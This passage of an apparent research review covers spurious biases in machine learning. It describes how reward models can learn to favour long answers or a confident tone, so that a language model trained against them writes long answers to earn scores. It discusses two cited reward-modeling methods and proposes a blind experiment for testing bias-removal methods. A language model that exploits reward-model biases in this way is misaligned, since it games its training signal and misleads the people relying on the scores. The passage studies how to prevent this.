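### Naming the good qualities instead

The same problem arises in training language models. A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one, and then scores a language model's answers during training. If the better answers are usually more accurate and longer, the reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and the language model may then learn to write long answers.

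Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, name length and formatting as typical biases but do not use them to build their training data. They ask a language model which qualities should count, such as factuality and relevance. To make the reward model sensitive to these qualities, they create pairs of answers that differ in one of them. They also create pairs that differ mainly in other ways and mark these as ties.

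This replaces a list of biases with a list of good qualities, which may be easier to write because a bad answer can look good in endless ways. But if the list leaves out a real quality, such as a suitable level of detail, some of the supposed ties may train the reward model to ignore that quality.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) focuses on one good quality, how well an answer fits the prompt's intention. It estimates this fit by predicting the prompt from the answer, and uses that estimate as an extra training signal. With a model of 9 billion parameters, the method improved accuracy by 3.6% over an ordinary reward model on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. This overall improvement does not show which unnamed biases have become weaker. To find out whether a reward model favours a confident tone, for example, someone would have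 to think of tone and write equally good answers that differ only in tone.

### Swapped tasks and hidden biases

Lin and colleagues proved that no method can succeed on every task from inputs and task labels alone. This settles part of the dispute over label-free methods, but not how often a general assumption fits real tasks. ShortcutProbe's results offer some support for these methods, and developers usually know what they want a model to recognise even if they cannot list everything it should ignore. On coloured digits with weak or rare biases, however, the usual assumption did more harm than the bias.

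An experiment could separate these views if the people who test the methods are not the people who develop them. The testers would prepare pairs of tasks with identical training data but opposite signals, like the two versions of the coloured digits. They would add datasets with several weak biases and datasets with none. Each development team would receive the training data and one of the following:

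- nothing else;
- a one-sentence description of the task;
- a list of half the biases;
- bias labels for a small validation set;
- bias labels for all the training data.

The teams would fix all their settings before the testers measured accuracy on every combination of biases, including the unlisted ones. In the first condition, no method can do well on both tasks in a pair, so a team that did would have received information some other way. If a one-sentence description of the task raised accuracy nearly to the level reached with full labels, without harming the models trained on unbiased data, then developers could describe the task instead of naming the biases. If accuracy rose only with the list or the validation labels, someone would still have to specify the bias in advance.

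Testers can only plant biases they can think of, so the experiment should also include ordinary datasets with follow-up data from a new hospital, country or year. A method that avoids hidden biases should lose less accuracy on the new data than ordinary training does, even if nobody can say which biases it has avoided.
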